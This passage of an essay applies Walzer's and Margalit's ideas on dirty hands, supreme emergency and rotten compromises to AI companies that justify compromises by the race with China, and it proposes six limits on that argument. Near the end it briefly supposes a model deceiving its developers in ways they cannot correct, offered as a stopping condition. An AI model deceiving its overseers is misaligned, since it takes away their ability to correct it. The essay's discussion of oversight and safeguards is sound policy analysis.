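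Critics of the race can misuse the inequality as easily as companies can. If *M* is a million, anyone can demand an end to nearly any AI project by saying it might raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.0002. The fault lies more in multiplying a guess by an enormous number and treating the product as knowledge than in worrying about China. Both sides need some limit on how they use such calculations.

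Companies have sometimes refused deals, as Anthropic did with Chinese-owned customers and the Pentagon, so the argument has not led it to accept every compromise. But the argument favoured the Pentagon deal, and only fixed rules independent of the argument prevented it.

### Dirty hands

Walzer's 1973 paper is about people who do wrong for a good purpose. He thinks a candidate should sometimes make a deal with a dishonest party boss to win an election, but that the deal is still wrong and the candidate should feel guilty. Such a politician has "dirty hands" because he has overridden a moral rule that still applies.

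Many philosophers find this contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes Kai Nielsen's view that someone who chooses the lesser evil has simply acted rightly and isn't guilty, even if they feel that way. Absolutists, by contrast, think that some acts, such as deliberately killing innocent people, are always wrong and never justified.

If a rule still counts after someone breaks it, the victims may have a claim to compensation. Stephen de Wijze, another philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia, argues that a democracy owes restitution to people it has harmed out of necessity. By that reasoning, a developer that needed to use copyrighted books to keep up with China would still owe the writers money.

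Someone who pleads necessity also has a duty to change the circumstances that created it. The encyclopedia's example is a leader who inherits an unjust war and has to continue it briefly to end it well. Unless the leader also tries to change the policies that led to the war, the plea of necessity "should ring hollow". A developer that says competition forces it to hurry should therefore support laws that would slow its competitors and itself equally. Amodei's proposals for legislation partly meet this standard, but his regret about taking Gulf money does not, because regret alone leaves the next company in the same position.

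Walzer adds that the candidate has chosen his situation, and that people outside politics probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. George, the unemployed chemist in Williams's example, could refuse the laboratory job on that ground. A frontier developer has already chosen such a position, and that choice commits it to trying to succeed, but only "within rational limits", in Walzer's words.

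### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer sets a much stricter standard for overriding the most basic moral rules. He thinks a government may attack innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He argues that Britain faced such a danger from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. A distant horror does not meet the standard, nor does an imminent but ordinary defeat. Walzer warns that "emergency" and "crisis" are often cant words that prepare people to accept brutality.

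Walzer gives an example of a leader who declared an emergency too soon. In 1939 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, used the phrase "supreme emergency" to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway to stop ships from carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which already knew of the plans, invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply was safe for the rest of the war. He thinks Britain was seeking a quick victory rather than avoiding defeat, so the operation was expedient but not necessary.

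A permanent world dictatorship could be horrifying enough to meet Walzer's standard. Showing that one is imminent is much harder when the best Chinese models are several months behind and may be falling further back. Supporters of the race can reply that AI threats develop faster than military ones, so a country that waits for proof of an emergency may act too late. But companies could have said the same in 2023 and could say it again in 2030, so this reply doesn't show that the present moment is exceptional.

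Most commercial compromises do not need a supreme emergency to justify them, because accepting an investment is far less serious than bombing a city. Walzer's standard matters more when a company exposes outsiders to serious danger. Churchill thought that the justice of Britain's cause gave it extra rights, but Walzer objects that the rights Churchill wanted to override belonged to the Norwegians, who had done nothing to lose them. Similarly, people whom a badly tested model might harm do not lose their claim to protection just because the Chinese government is authoritarian.

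Philosophers also disagree about how serious a danger must be to justify dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Walzer later restricted dirty hands to cases in which a community's continued existence is at stake. It objects that he conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of their way of life, which can change a great deal without anyone dying. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends the supreme emergency doctrine as tightly limited. The objection to Walzer is important for AI because a developer can start by describing mass death and end by defending its country's market share. The developer should therefore specify which loss it is trying to prevent.

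### Rotten compromises

Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that combines cruelty with humiliation. He argues that we must avoid such agreements "come what may", because a regime that does not treat people as human attacks the basis of morality. He thinks that rotten compromises are rare, that most political compromises are good, and that others are shabby but not bad enough to rule out in every case.

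Margalit argues that a compromise can be rotten because of its content or because of the partner. The Munich agreement was rotten mainly because of the partner, since Hitler stood for the destruction of morality. The American Constitution was rotten because it accepted slavery, even though many of its signers were admirable. Margalit compares the acceptance of slavery to a cockroach in soup, which ruins the whole bowl. He holds people responsible only for the options open to them at the time, but abolition was already a real option for the founders.

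Even this rule leaves room for judgement. A review in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, notes that Margalit finds compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, because Stalin's regime was cruel but did not exclude whole groups from humanity on principle. Margalit is also unsure about coercion, and thinks a deal with an inhuman regime that has nuclear weapons may be permissible, depending on the facts.

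His account still allows for limits on compromise that the inequality can't express. He contrasts two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, people can exchange anything for something else, so a compromise is always possible. In the religious picture, some things must not be traded. Multiplying probabilities by losses belongs entirely to the economic picture, so a company that reasons only this way will conclude that anything can be traded for a large enough benefit.

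### Six limits

Together with Rotblat's story, these ideas suggest six limits on the competition argument:

1. Necessity: no less harmful course would achieve the same end.
2. Causal link: the company can trace the steps from this compromise to a smaller chance of authoritarian dominance.
3. Proportion: the gain exceeds the cost, including the added risk of catastrophe and the effect of earlier compromises.
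4. Fixed prohibitions: the compromise breaks none of a short list of rules that no calculation can override.
5. Stopping conditions: the company has said beforehand what would make it end the compromise.
6. Outside judge: someone who does not profit from the compromise checks whether it meets the other limits.

Fear of Chinese domination can keep people from noticing that nothing links a compromise to preventing it. Bauschard calls Amodei's claim about Chinese domination an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. A company that uses this claim to justify a compromise needs an even longer chain. The compromise has to bring in money or time, the money or time has to improve the company's models, the better models have to extend the American lead, and the longer lead has to make domination less likely. If each of these four steps has an even chance of holding, all four hold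 only about one time in 16.

Even someone who cares only about results can have reason to accept fixed prohibitions. People who calculate badly can get better results by following rules, and a company that has to guess at *dp* and *dq* will calculate badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Henry Shue once allowed for torture in extreme cases but later dismissed the imagined cases as "dreamland". In stories about a ticking bomb, the interrogators know that they have the right prisoner and that torture will work. A story in which one contract or launch date decides who rules the world leaves out just as much doubt.

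A developer's list might forbid lying to safety evaluators, releasing a model that has failed a test for catastrophic danger, and helping a government persecute its citizens. Any of these rules could be wrong in an extraordinary case, which is a good reason to keep the list short. Walzer himself rejects the maxim that one should do justice even if the heavens fall.

A company that sets conditions for stopping should not be able to change them on its own. Anthropic originally promised to pause under a clear condition that it announced in advance, but it later replaced that promise. If the change had required an outside body's consent, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone with less to gain from it.

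An outside judge can't measure *dp* or *dq* either, but has less reason to bias the estimates. In the encyclopedia's example, hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture the debtor, even if nothing else would recover the money. Similarly, voters who want America to lead in AI have not approved whatever a developer does for that purpose. A government is not an ideal judge, since it may want a military advantage for itself. Independent evaluators could check a company's safety claims, while courts and legislators decide which risks it may impose on other people.

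### Gulf investment and an early release

The six limits give different results for two compromises that developers have faced. One is Anthropic's acceptance of money from Abu Dhabi. The other is releasing a model early, with less testing, to match an American competitor. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2 comes close to this, but the second column describes the general case.

| Limit | Gulf investment | Early release |
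|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Plausible in July 2025, weak by May 2026 | Weak, since a delay usually costs sales and not a place at the frontier |
| Causal link | Money buys compute, but other investors could supply it | Almost none, since America leads whichever company is first |
| Proportion | Small gain, and a cost that depends on the terms | Little or no gain, and some added risk |
| Fixed prohibitions | Acceptable if investors get no control and no help with repression | Unacceptable if it breaks a promise to finish a test |
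| Stopping condition | None made public | None, since another launch always follows |
| Outside judge | The company's leaders decided | The developer's management decides |

The investment passes some of these tests, because Anthropic plausibly needed the money at first and Amodei wanted to limit investors to a financial stake. By Margalit's standard, the deal looks shabby rather than rotten. In 2009 Margalit declined to call even Iran's government an inhuman regime, though he thought it might be becoming one. A minority stake in an American company also does little to keep Abu Dhabi's rulers in power. Selling them surveillance tools would be much closer to his definition of a rotten compromise.

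Margalit also points out that a full compromise recognises the other side as a legitimate partner, a drawback that is easy to overlook when weighing the compromise. A company that warns about authoritarian AI gives an authoritarian government some respectability by taking it as a shareholder, whatever the size of the stake.

The deal's weakest point is its duration. Anthropic could have said in 2025 that it would take Gulf money only until other investors offered enough. By May 2026, that condition would have ruled out taking more money from Abu Dhabi. Anthropic set no such condition, and its relationship with Gulf investors continued after the need for their money had passed.

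The competition argument gives the early release almost no support, though the release may look more innocent because no dictator profits from it. If OpenAI launches a model three weeks after Google rather than one week after, the United States is just as far ahead of China. *dp* is then close to zero, and multiplying *L* by zero gives zero however terrible a Chinese victory would be. Any rise in *dq* from shorter testing is enough to make the release a mistake. The early launch may even help Chinese developers by giving them a new model to distil sooner.

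Over years, lost sales weaken a company, and strong American competitors keep the country ahead. This justifies avoiding a two-week delay only if the developer would lose customers it could not win back, and customers who can leave quickly can also return quickly. If every American developer would suffer by waiting alone, the remedy is a common testing period, which would also protect them from one another. The need to match a domestic competitor is a commercial reason, and a company should defend the decision on those grounds without mentioning China.

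Releasing a model early to match a Chinese one would be a harder case, because waiting might affect which country's products people adopt. The company would still have to show that a few weeks made a difference and that the tests it shortened were unimportant.

### Amodei's promise to stop

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This publicly commits Anthropic to a kind of stopping condition that the rivalry with China would not override, and employees and journalists can hold him to it.

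But the condition is very hard to meet. Amodei would stop if he came to believe safe AI was impossible, not if he thought the next model was likely to be dangerous. Someone who gave humanity a 5% chance of building superintelligence safely would still believe it was possible. Even Hubinger, who fears that AI may kill everyone within a decade, could keep this promise and carry on.

The promise also covers the easiest case, in which nobody can build AI safely. A Chinese project would then fail as badly as an American one, so winning the race would bring no advantage. By the competition argument's own reasoning, Anthropic would lose little by stopping. The decision is harder if developers could make AI safe, but not at the speed at which they are building it. Amodei's answer in that case is to slow down, by no more than the lead over China allows. If the safety work needed three years and the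 lead was six months, his promise to stop would not apply, and his answer would allow a slowdown of at most six months.

He names no evidence that would change Anthropic's mind, and the company itself would decide whether its mind had changed. The people who would have to change their minds have large shareholdings, and their company has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after their original reason for joining disappeared, though they had much less money at stake.

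Speaking only for himself, Holden Karnofsky was more specific in his 2025 interview with Wiblin. He said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, for example whether it would persuade governments to regulate or merely make other companies laugh. He did not think he could draw a line in advance. This describes a hard political judgement reasonably well, but it leaves the decision open when commercial pressure would be strongest.

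Anthropic could make the promise stronger without predicting every danger. For instance, it could promise to stop training more capable models if outside evaluators find that its best model is deceiving its developers in ways they can't correct, and to resume only when the evaluators agree that the problem is fixed. It would also have to say whether "stop" covers sales and internal use as well as training. This rule might still halt work that would have turned out well, but Anthropic would have accepted that risk in advance, and people who own none of its shares would decide whether it had to stop.
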